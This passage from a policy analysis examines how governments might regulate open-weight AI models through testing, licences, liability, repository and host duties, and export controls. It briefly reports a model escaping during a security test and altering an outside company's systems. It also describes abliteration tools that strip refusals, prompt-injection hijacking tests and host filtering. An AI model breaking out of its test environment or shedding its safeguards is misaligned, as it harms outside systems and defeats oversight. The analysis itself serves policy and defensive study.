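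MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the August framework, publishing the weights would alone exempt the new version from review, although Meta would have less control over it after release.

Critics argue that reviewing an open model is pointless because attackers will strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy replies, as Gomes does, that closed models can lose their safeguards too. Worst-case testing, in which testers remove the safeguards themselves, answers the objection better because its results still apply after an attacker does the same. To pass, a developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, which would give developers a reason to invest in data filtering.

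Another objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on files that people copy around the world within minutes. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that governments ban guns anyway. A ban on a dangerous model could apply to Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, which would make the weights harder for attackers to get and run, at least for a model the size of Kimi.

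MacCarthy proposes to reach Chinese developers by requiring any model sold in the United States to pass the tests, and to use that requirement as leverage in talks with China. Amodei also thinks testing would have to be global to be effective.

The argument for testing models without the power to restrict their release is much the same as the argument for disclosure, which is that hosts, deployers and defenders can act on the results. For example, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. None worked, and that result is useful to a business even if criminals could misuse the model.

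Defenders could benefit most from testing before release. The June order set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and it allows trusted partners to use a covered model early to protect critical infrastructure. If a developer gave these partners an open model a month before publishing it, they could use it to find and fix some flaws before attackers could use it to find the same ones. This would reduce the harm even though nobody could block the release.

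How much this helps depends on the danger. Software companies can fix many flaws within weeks, although customers may take longer to install the fixes. Vaccines and other defences against a new pathogen take much longer to develop and distribute, so a month's warning that a model could help someone make such a pathogen would achieve little. MacCarthy's argument is therefore strongest for biology, which the American benchmark leaves out.

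According to CDT, American courts look for clear criteria and a right of appeal, so a power to block releases would also need both. If officials could block releases under the August framework's vague definitions, companies would have to guess what was allowed. Publishing the criteria would be a sensible first step even if the government never sought that power.

### When testing becomes a restriction

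A testing requirement becomes a restriction on releasing weights when a developer has done the required tests and still can't publish. The time a developer needs to run its own tests is not such a restriction, since the developer can begin them during training and decide when to finish.

| Rule | Does it restrict weights? |
|---|---|
| The developer must run certain tests and send officials the results, but may then publish whatever they show | No |
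| The developer may volunteer for a 30-day government review and may leave it at any time | No |
| The developer must wait 30 days, or until officials finish their own tests | Yes, by delaying publication |
| The model must pass a test, or an official must approve it | Yes, because publication requires a licence |
| Officials may forbid a release after seeing the results, but the developer need not wait for their decision | Only if they forbid it |

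A compulsory version of the American review would fall in the third row even if officials approved every model. The existing scheme falls in the second, at least formally. MacCarthy calls it "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses to take part may face export controls or other intervention. If officials used that threat to hold back an open model, they would be restricting the release of its weights without the published criteria or rights of appeal that a licensing law could provide.

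## Licences, deployer duties and liability

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the licence is its only means of controlling how people use them. Governments can do more without stopping developers from publishing. They can place duties on whoever modifies or deploys the model, make companies pay for the harm they cause, and prosecute people who commit crimes with it.

### Licences and acceptable use policies

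A licence is permission to do something that the owner of a legal right could otherwise forbid. The owner of a program's copyright can sue anyone who copies the program without following its licence for infringement. A developer that doesn't want people to write malicious software with its model can list that use as forbidden in an acceptable use policy and make compliance with the policy a condition of the licence. Meta does this with its Llama models. Some developers use "responsible AI" licences, which require anyone who passes the model on to pass on the restrictions too.

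Most popular open-weight models have no acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of 500 frequently downloaded models and found that 21.2% had such a policy, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow almost any use. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the researchers did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

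A use policy may also be unenforceable. Copyright generally requires a human author, and a computer sets a model's weights during training. No court has settled whether weights qualify for copyright, but Chae and colleagues think they are less likely to qualify than source code. If they don't, a user who ignores the licence doesn't infringe copyright.

The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but only if the user had agreed to the terms. A list of prohibitions needs that agreement, unlike an open-source licence, which only grants permission. American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms linked from the bookseller's web pages. Someone who gets the weights from a friend or a file-sharing network may never have seen the developer's page.

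Many usage policies conflict with the licence they accompany. Apache 2.0 gives broad rights to use and modify the work, sets out all the conditions for redistributing it, and does not require users to accept anything. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 and separately posts a list of forbidden uses has already permitted those uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of activity.

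Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July, a developer's licence can restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety without losing the AI Act's exemption for open-source models, provided the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. The developer may also verify users' identities before a download. A licence that bans commercial use, or requires companies with many users to ask for separate permission, does not qualify for the exemption.

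Even a valid policy needs someone to enforce it. The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot see breaches and gains little by suing a user who has harmed someone else. The person harmed generally cannot enforce the licence because they were never a party to it.

Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for AI models. It would cover rights other than copyright and include the use policy in the licence. They also suggest requiring people to acknowledge the terms before downloading. These changes would remove the conflict between licence and policy and make it easier to show that the first downloader had agreed, but would do little about copies that people pass on privately.

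Use policies still influence businesses, though they do not deter someone planning a crime. A bank that breaks a licence could lose the right to use a model it has built products on, so its lawyers will probably read the terms first.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the developer. Someone who changes a model significantly becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's rough test for a significant change is whether it used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

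A modifier would have to train a 30-trillion-token model on about 10 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. Removing safeguards takes far less training: Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes could be enough, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Even training on 10 million tokens, many more than a few dozen examples would normally contain, would take only a millionth of the computing that triggers the duties.

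Modifiers often can't find out how much computing the developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks.

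The Commission has a reasonable motive for setting the threshold so high, since a clinic that teaches a model medical vocabulary shouldn't have to do a large laboratory's paperwork. But the threshold also exempts people who remove a model's refusals, which makes its abilities available to anyone who couldn't have bypassed the refusals themselves.

The guidelines could be read to cover such changes, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough in principle to make the modifier a provider, and the compute test is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower. It says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and repeats the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission could close much of the gap by adding a second test for anyone who publishes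 a version with its safeguards deliberately removed, however little computing the removal took.

A company that builds a model into a product can also take on the developer's duties. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution of a model, and a company sells a product containing that model in the EU anyway, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider.

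### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. National laws based on the directive will cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

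The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its maker supplies non-commercially. Uploading it to an open repository does not by itself count as commercial. A university that publishes weights for research would probably be exempt. A company's release is harder to classify, because supplying a free product can still be commercial. Moonshot gives away Kimi's weights but also sells access to the model, so a victim could argue that the free release promotes the paid service.

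A business that builds exempt software into its own product is liable for the software's defects, while the people who wrote the software are not. This puts the cost on the party that chose to sell the product and could have tested it first.

People harmed by a foreign manufacturer's product can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU, according to a European Parliament summary. A downloaded model may have neither. The AI Act exempts foreign developers of open-source models from appointing a representative unless the model has systemic risk, so the deployer may be the only party in Europe to sue.

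The directive also leaves out much of the damage that AI misuse is likely to cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data, but not property used only for work, purely financial losses or invasions of privacy. If an attacker encrypted a company's files, the company would therefore have to rely on other laws.

Whether a product is defective depends on the safety the public is entitled to expect. Warnings can't make an unsafe product safe, so a developer could not defend itself merely by pointing to its acceptable use policy. Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse "that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration. This requirement would be hard to extend to someone using a model to make a nerve agent.

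The directive also takes account of how long a product stays under its maker's control, including through updates. The provider of a closed model keeps that control, so a court could hold it responsible for a flaw it left in place. The developer of an open-weight model could argue that its control ended when users downloaded the weights. The loss of control that makes open weights risky could therefore reduce the developer's liability.

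### American state law on deployers

State laws on deployers mostly cover particular uses of AI, and they apply whether the model is open or closed. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage people to commit crimes or harm themselves. The state attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot correct. Because the state must prove intent, the law does not cover a business that carelessly runs a model without safeguards.

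California's SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to have procedures for preventing content that encourages suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A company that builds such a chatbot on an open-weight model must comply even if the model's developer built in no safeguards, so it may have to add its own.

Another California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new kind of claim, so a victim must still show that the defendant did something wrong. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, but postponed it before it took effect. It mainly addressed discrimination, rather than weapons or hacking.

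Ordinary negligence law fills some of the gaps. A victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the damage by breaching it. American courts have not settled whether stricter product liability rules also cover AI. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by readers who became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, reasoning that ideas are not products. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed. An AI system that gives dangerous advice has features of both the book and the app.

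### Criminal law and the user

Criminal laws that don't mention AI still apply to people who use a model to commit crimes. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids breaking into computers, and a person who develops a biological agent for use as a weapon can be imprisoned for life. The biological weapons law also covers attempts and conspiracies, so police can act before anyone is hurt. But they must first learn of the plan, and a private copy of a model sends no alert when a user asks it for help.

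Prosecuting someone who supplied a modified model is harder. US federal law makes it a crime to distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the distributor intends it to be used in a violent federal crime, or gives it to a particular person knowing that the person intends such a crime. Someone who uploads an uncensored model for the public may have neither that intent nor that knowledge. British law is stricter on hacking tools. Under the Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. That could apply to someone who fine-tunes a model for hacking and shares it, though a prosecutor would have to prove that belief.

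### Tracing one harm

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model. Someone using a pseudonym removes its refusals and uploads the altered model. A small software firm builds a paid coding assistant on that version and adds no filter. A customer uses the assistant to write ransomware that locks a hospital's computers. Doctors have to postpone an operation, and the patient suffers lasting injury as a result. The patient could sue several parties.

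| Defendant | What the patient would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| User | The user launched the attack, and the delay caused the injury | Finding the user, who may have no money |
| Deployer | In the EU, a defect in the assistant caused the injury. In the US, the firm was careless and the attack was foreseeable | The firm will blame the user |
| Modifier | In the EU, the modifier substantially changed the model and supplied it commercially, and a defect in it caused the injury. In the US, carelessness and foreseeability | The modifier is anonymous and gave the model away |
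| Developer | In the EU, the release was commercial and a defect already present in the original caused the injury. In the US, carelessness and foreseeability | Two other parties and a crime came between the release and the injury |

The deployer is the most promising of the four parties to hold liable. It is identifiable, it charged money, and it could have added a filter or chosen a different model. In the EU, it could not escape liability just because a criminal also contributed to the damage.

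In the EU, someone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. According to a chart of the directive by the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, modifiers can avoid liability if the damage came from a part they did not change. Here the modifier removed the safeguard that might have prevented the harm, so this defence would probably fail. The developer could use the modification to argue that the defect did not exist at release. The patient might reply that the model was already defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove. But if current methods can't produce durable safeguards, a court may decide that the public is not entitled to expect them.

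The problem of marginal risk also arises in proving causation. If the attacker could have written the same ransomware with another free model, an American developer sued over the attack would argue that its own model made no difference. That argument becomes stronger for each developer as more open models with similar abilities are released, even if together those models make attacks more common.

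A developer can also rely on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because terrorists used their services. Publishing a general-purpose model looks similar, but that case was about aiding terrorism, not negligence. A patient suing for negligence could point to the developer's own worst-case tests showing that its model was good at writing ransomware.

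When several parties are liable under the directive, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The deployer might have to pay everything and then pursue the others. It would probably get nothing from the modifier. Licences such as Apache 2.0 also disclaim liability to the software's users, but those disclaimers do not bind the patient, who never accepted the licence.

The patient might do better to sue the hospital for failing to keep backups.

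### Liability as an incentive

Lawsuits compensate victims after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying damages can also lead a company to prevent it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a deployer's service has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, and that a filter costing $200,000 a year would halve that chance. If the deployer had to pay for all the damage, the filter would be worth buying because it would cut expected damages from $1 million to $500,000 a year, saving more than it costs.

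If only one victim in five could prove a case, the filter would save the deployer an expected $100,000, which is less than the filter costs. If every victim could win but the firm had only $5 million in assets, the expected saving would be $50,000, because the firm could go bankrupt instead of paying the rest. Compulsory insurance would help with small firms, because the insurer would pay the larger claims and could charge a lower premium to firms with filters.

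Liability could also strengthen testing rules that give officials no power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework of this kind, which would let developers publish if CAISI misses its evaluation deadline. The institute described liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, as the backstop for the framework's other duties. A developer that ignored an alarming test result could still publish the model but would have to defend that choice in court.

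Too much liability could work like a ban, because many developers would stop publishing even mostly harmless weights if they had to pay for any harm that anyone caused with them. One way to avoid this is a safe harbour, which protects a company from certain legal claims if it meets set conditions. Public Knowledge (2024), an American consumer group, discussed a safe harbour for open models that would depend on certification and testing. This would give developers a reason to test carefully, but the protection would need to expire or exclude dangers that a developer already knew about. Otherwise a developer could rely on an old certificate after new fine-tuning methods had made its model more dangerous.

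### The Manhattan Institute's proposal

On 23 October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a different kind of safe harbour in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The safe harbour would protect AI companies from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, but not from lawsuits by people their models harm.

Leading laboratories had asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour so that they could cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute suggests granting it but requiring any laboratory that uses it to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

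The proposal's main aim is to compete with China. It argues that Chinese models are popular partly because American open releases are irregular, which makes it hard for businesses to plan around them. Regular releases would also let more hosts compete to offer American models, which should lower prices. The safety benefit is that independent evaluators would test some open models that might otherwise have been released with less scrutiny. Companies that declined the offer could publish weights as before, so the plan would not restrict release.

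The case for any antitrust protection is disputed. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. The request was for a broad exemption that would let companies slow AI development together, which goes well beyond sharing information about thieves.

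Antitrust specialists seem mostly to oppose an exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them how the law should treat such agreements for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most rejected a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as letters telling companies whether the agencies would challenge a planned agreement. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that a Supreme Court decision on professional engineers may prevent courts from weighing competition against safety, and feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete.

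These experts were not asked about the Manhattan Institute's proposed trade, but their answers raise a problem for it. If companies can already cooperate on security under existing law, perhaps with a reassuring letter, they have little reason to give up their weights in return for an exemption.

The release schedule is also a safety concern. A company that has promised a model by a certain date will want the evaluation to end in time, and a mistaken approval can't be reversed. The plan would be safer if a failed or unfinished evaluation automatically postponed the release and the company kept its antitrust protection.

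### Who responds to these rules

*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to behave well but does not address non-commercial misuse. The same is broadly true of licences and deployer duties, which work best on companies with assets and customers to lose. Amazon, for example, publishes weights, runs a hosting service and would find it hard to avoid a court judgment in either the United States or Europe.

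As with disclosure duties, a foreign developer's legal exposure depends on where it does business. The EU has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. An American victim who won damages from a Chinese company that only uploads weights might struggle to collect them in China.

Criminals and people who modify models anonymously have little reason to respond to any of these rules, apart from the threat of prison, which depends on the police finding them. Hackers working for a hostile government may not face even that threat. The rules can still hinder unskilled attackers by discouraging businesses from offering models without safeguards. Those attackers would then have to find and run a suitable model themselves, which is difficult mainly with the largest models.

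## Duties for repositories, hosts and cloud companies

Most people who want to misuse an open-weight model need a repository to get the weights from and, unless the model is small, a host or cloud company to run it on. These businesses have addresses and assets, so a government can place duties on them even when it can't reach the developer or identify the user. The duties lose most of their effect once a model is running on the user's own machine.

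### What repositories allow

Hugging Face already has rules about uploads. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces clauses from the April 2025 version, which bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. According to ConductAtlas, it also restricts malicious code and unauthorised access to computers. Before uploading a model, users must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this clause as a duty on Australian users, so it may not apply elsewhere.

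The company can remove a model, disable access to it, or close the uploader's account. It can also act against models that break no listed rule if it sees a new kind of risk. ConductAtlas points out that the clause allowing this gives no criteria for such decisions and doesn't commit the company to giving notice. Uploaders who disagree can complain to the company or go to a certified outside body that settles disputes.

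In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face said it would step into conflicts between users and uploaders "only when necessary". It judges a model by where it came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. GitHub, where programmers share code, takes a similar approach. Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, moderators consider how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains and which sites it links to. This context matters because a model altered for security research may have the same weights as one altered for crime. But uploaders write most of the context themselves, so a criminal can describe an upload as research.

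These rules have not kept models without safeguards off the site. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted more than 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse. A free program called Heretic does this automatically, sometimes within a few minutes, after the user types two lines of instructions. The real number of models without safeguards is probably higher, since people also remove refusals in other ways and don't have to say so.

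Hugging Face evidently doesn't treat removing a model's refusals as a breach of its rules in itself, and there are good reasons not to. Researchers use the modified models to test defences, and a terrorism researcher told NPR that police might use them to simulate attacks.

A duty to label altered models would be less contentious than a ban. Uploaders would have to name the model they started from and state whether they had weakened its safeguards. This could keep a software firm from mistakenly building a product on an uncensored model. The label would not stop an attacker, who might even use it to find such models.

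Repositories could check the labels too. Hugging Face already works with Protect AI, which scans models for malicious code and shows users the results before they download (eSafety's *Hugging Face*). That scan protects the person downloading the file, but not the people whom the model might help someone harm. For popular models, a repository could also send each one a few hundred harmful requests and compare its refusals with those of the original model.

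### Removal and copies

Under a notice-and-removal rule, a platform must respond when someone reports unlawful content. Hugging Face has such a procedure for copyright. If the uploader properly contests a complaint, the person who complained has 14 business days to take legal action. A similar procedure for dangerous models would be harder to run because the platform would have to judge what a model can do as well as who owns it.

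Hugging Face's record on voluntary removal is uneven. Journalists working on Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* sent the company links to models for making sexual images of teenage celebrities, and it removed some of them. It also took down two models that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing, but left up similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. A badly drafted removal law could lead to more decisions like this one. If a platform is fined for leaving up dangerous models but not for taking down harmless ones, it will remove almost anything that attracts a complaint. Uploaders would need a right of appeal, and the platform should have to publish what it removed and why.

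Users also re-upload models that a platform deletes. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people after pressure from payment companies. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and thousands soon appeared on Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. A repository can block exact copies by comparing each new file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the hashes of banned files. However, changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash.

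Removing an abliterated model does even less, because anyone with the original weights and a tool like Heretic can make another in minutes. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that he was working to keep the program available if platforms took such models down. Removal is more useful against versions that are hard to reproduce, such as one trained on specialist data about weapons.

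### What hosts can see

Because a host can read requests and answers, lawmakers could require it to check its customers' identities, filter dangerous exchanges, watch for patterns of misuse, and report serious cases. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls that don't achieve their aims, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

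The filter is usually a separate, smaller model that scores each request and answer and blocks the worst ones. Users can't fine-tune it away, because it runs on the host's computers. An open model that no longer refuses anything can therefore still be reasonably safe behind a good filter.

Filters make mistakes, and real attacks are rare, so most alerts will be false. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a host handles 10 million requests a day, ten of which are dangerous. Its filter catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would raise nine correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Requiring hosts to report every alert to the police would overwhelm the police with false reports.

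The host can do better by looking at accounts instead of single requests. If each customer sends 20 requests a day, the host has 500,000 customers. The chance that a harmless customer triggers two or more false alerts in a day is about 0.02%, assuming the errors are independent, which leaves roughly 90 accounts for staff to review. In practice the errors would cluster, because a security engineer might trigger the filter all day. Customer checks help with this, because a host that has verified a security firm can give it a looser filter and look harder at an anonymous account making the same requests.

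### What hosts do now

Safeguards vary among companies that run models for others. Mistral, which runs models as well as publishing them, reserves the right to monitor customers' use automatically. Hugging Face also acts as a host, since its *Terms of Service* cover running models as well as storing them. Its Spaces section lets visitors use models through a web page. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found almost no safeguards on Spaces in July 2026. Seven of the nine image-editing tools it tested produced fake nudes without testers trying to get around a safeguard, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

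Spaces may be the strongest case for a legal duty on hosts, because visitors need no technical skill or powerful computer, and Hugging Face could filter the images on its own machines without deleting anyone's weights.

Customer checks are less developed. Anthropic had to switch off two models for everyone to comply with the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, because it couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time (Khawam). A small host running dozens of open models is unlikely to have better customer records than Anthropic, which has a great deal of money and serves only its own closed models.

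A sensible rule would require customers to provide more identification as the risk rises, perhaps an email address for light use and proof of identity for heavy use of a very capable model. It would also need to cover intermediaries such as OpenRouter. The host may know only the intermediary, so whoever deals with the end user should do the checking. An attacker could still divide a plan among several hosts so that none of them sees the whole. To detect this, hosts would have to share reports, much as banks do about suspected money laundering.

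Developers have some influence over hosts through their licences. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. The clause appears to have a commercial purpose, but a developer could use such an agreement to require filters and customer checks.

Monitoring also reduces the privacy that attracts people to open models. A law firm, for example, may not want a host to read about its clients' affairs. The law could let hosts filter exchanges automatically and store only those flagged, though this would make slow, careful misuse harder to spot afterwards.

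### Liability for hosting Chinese models

During the dispute that followed Kimi K3's release, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Sharma described the plan in September 2026, along with possible Entity List designations and sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said were "on the table". The White House does not appear to have issued the order.

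Such an order would depend on where a model came from, regardless of what the host did. An American company that runs Kimi on American servers doesn't have to send customers' data to Moonshot, and it can filter requests like any other host. If the risk of lawsuits made it drop the model, some customers would switch to an American model such as Amazon's Ergo. Others would probably go to Moonshot's own service, where customers' data reaches a Chinese company and American officials have no access to records. Revenue from that service had reportedly already tripled since the release.

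Liability would reduce misuse more if it applied to every host, regardless of where the model was developed, but only when the host had failed to take reasonable precautions. Amazon would then have a reason to filter Kimi and Ergo equally well.

Sharma notes that Congress has so far enacted restrictions only through the government's own purchasing. One requires DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. She thinks a ban on downloads may be unlawful.

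### The cloud rule that never took effect

A cloud company can find out who its customers are, even though it often can't tell what they run. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Trump had asked for such a rule in an executive order on 19 January 2021, as a defence against foreign hackers who rent American servers (BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024)).

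The proposal also covered foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and the rule never took effect. The part about training was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked. The identity checks were based on an earlier Trump order, so the government could probably revive them without new legislation.

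Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have left much of the misuse of open models uncovered. It applied to foreign customers, so an American criminal could have rented a server without passing any check. Its AI provisions dealt with training, but someone misusing an open model only has to run it or fine-tune it briefly. The rule would mainly have helped investigators trace a rented server to a name after an attack.

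American chip export rules have since added know-your-customer duties. Under a January 2026 policy, Chinese buyers of certain advanced chips must vet their customers and keep blacklisted or military-linked organisations from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The policy relies on companies in China to carry out these checks, and American officials may have trouble verifying that they do.

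### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until last month, a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced American chip could legally rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power did not count as an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports.

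The rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together and covers chips whose use changes after the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

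"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of speed that export officials use. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill 2.8 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so running one copy takes 35 chips to store the weights and a few more for working memory. A customer could run about 20 copies and stay under the threshold.

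The rule therefore does little about misuse. A criminal group renting 40 chips won't trigger it, and neither will an American customer renting thousands. The rule could, however, leave Chinese developers with less computing power to train their next open model.

### Where export controls still reach

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models after publication, though "only at the right chokepoints". The American government tried controls at two chokepoints that year. In June it treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export that needed a licence, and in November it put controls on the chips inside data centres.

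The June order is on weaker legal ground. BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they couldn't download it. An essay in Harvard Law Review questioned whether the order fitted the export rules at all, since it named the models themselves rather than any controlled information they had produced. The November rule is easier to justify because chips are physical goods that the government already controls.

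Neither measure affects weights that people have already downloaded. The November rule abolished the Biden administration's January 2025 export category for model weights, which had covered only the most advanced closed models.

The remaining option is to control large-scale computing. MacCarthy thinks the main enforcement problem is facilities and customers outside American jurisdiction, and that only cooperation with other countries, especially China, can solve it. A host in a country with no customer checks could serve the same model to anyone with a payment card.

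### What it takes to run a model

How much a government can achieve through hosts and cloud companies depends on how many people need them. Memory is the main obstacle to running a model at home. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs open models on people's own computers. It can use compressed weights, which take up about four bits per parameter instead of the usual eight or 16 but lose some quality. The table shows the least memory that three models would need with their weights compressed this way.

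| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | What could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One H100, or a workstation with plenty of memory |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s |

By Lee and colleagues' figures, a powerful consumer graphics card costs about $3,400 and might have 24 gigabytes of memory. Holding Kimi in memory would take 59 such cards, which would cost about $200,000 before any other hardware. Renting 18 H100s at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $54 an hour. Almost everyone who uses a model this size, including most criminals, will therefore rent chips or go through a host, though a hostile government or a rich gang could buy its own chips.

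However, people without technical training can run small models with programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which rely on llama.cpp. Nobody knows how many do, because the models work offline and send no records to anyone. Lee and colleagues write that people still use language models mostly through cloud services.

Capable models will probably become easier to run on personal computers, without a host or cloud company. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If small models keep improving, a task that now requires a rack of rented chips could run on a laptop within a few years. Rules for hosts and cloud companies delay any particular danger, and they delay it longer when the harmful task needs a very large model.

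Repositories keep some influence over local use. Hugging Face supplies many of the models that people run at home, and since February 2026 it has employed the founding team of llama.cpp, which maintains software for running them. Hugging Face could make the software display a warning when a user loads a model without safeguards, although anyone could delete the warning because the code is open.

### One request by three routes

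Suppose someone wants to make a bomb from household products and asks an open model for instructions.

If the person uses a host, the host's filter may block the request. If the request gets past the filter, the answer may still trigger it. After several attempts, the host's staff could review the account, close it and give the police the customer's name.

The person could instead rent a chip from a cloud company, download an abliterated model and ask the same question. The cloud company would see a customer, a payment and a busy processor. It could in principle inspect the machine's memory, but few businesses would accept a provider that reads their data. If the police later had a suspect, the company's records could show when that person rented the chip.

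The person downloads a small abliterated model to a laptop and disconnects from the internet. The repository may have a record of the download, but it looks the same as thousands of harmless ones. The small model may give worse instructions, but no company can notice the plan. The police would have to learn of it in some other way, perhaps from a shopkeeper or a relative.

| Duty | Through a host | On rented chips | On the user's machine |
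|---|---|---|---|
| Repository removes altered models | Little effect, since the host picks the model | Delays the user | Delays the user |
| Host filters requests and answers | Could stop it | No effect | No effect |
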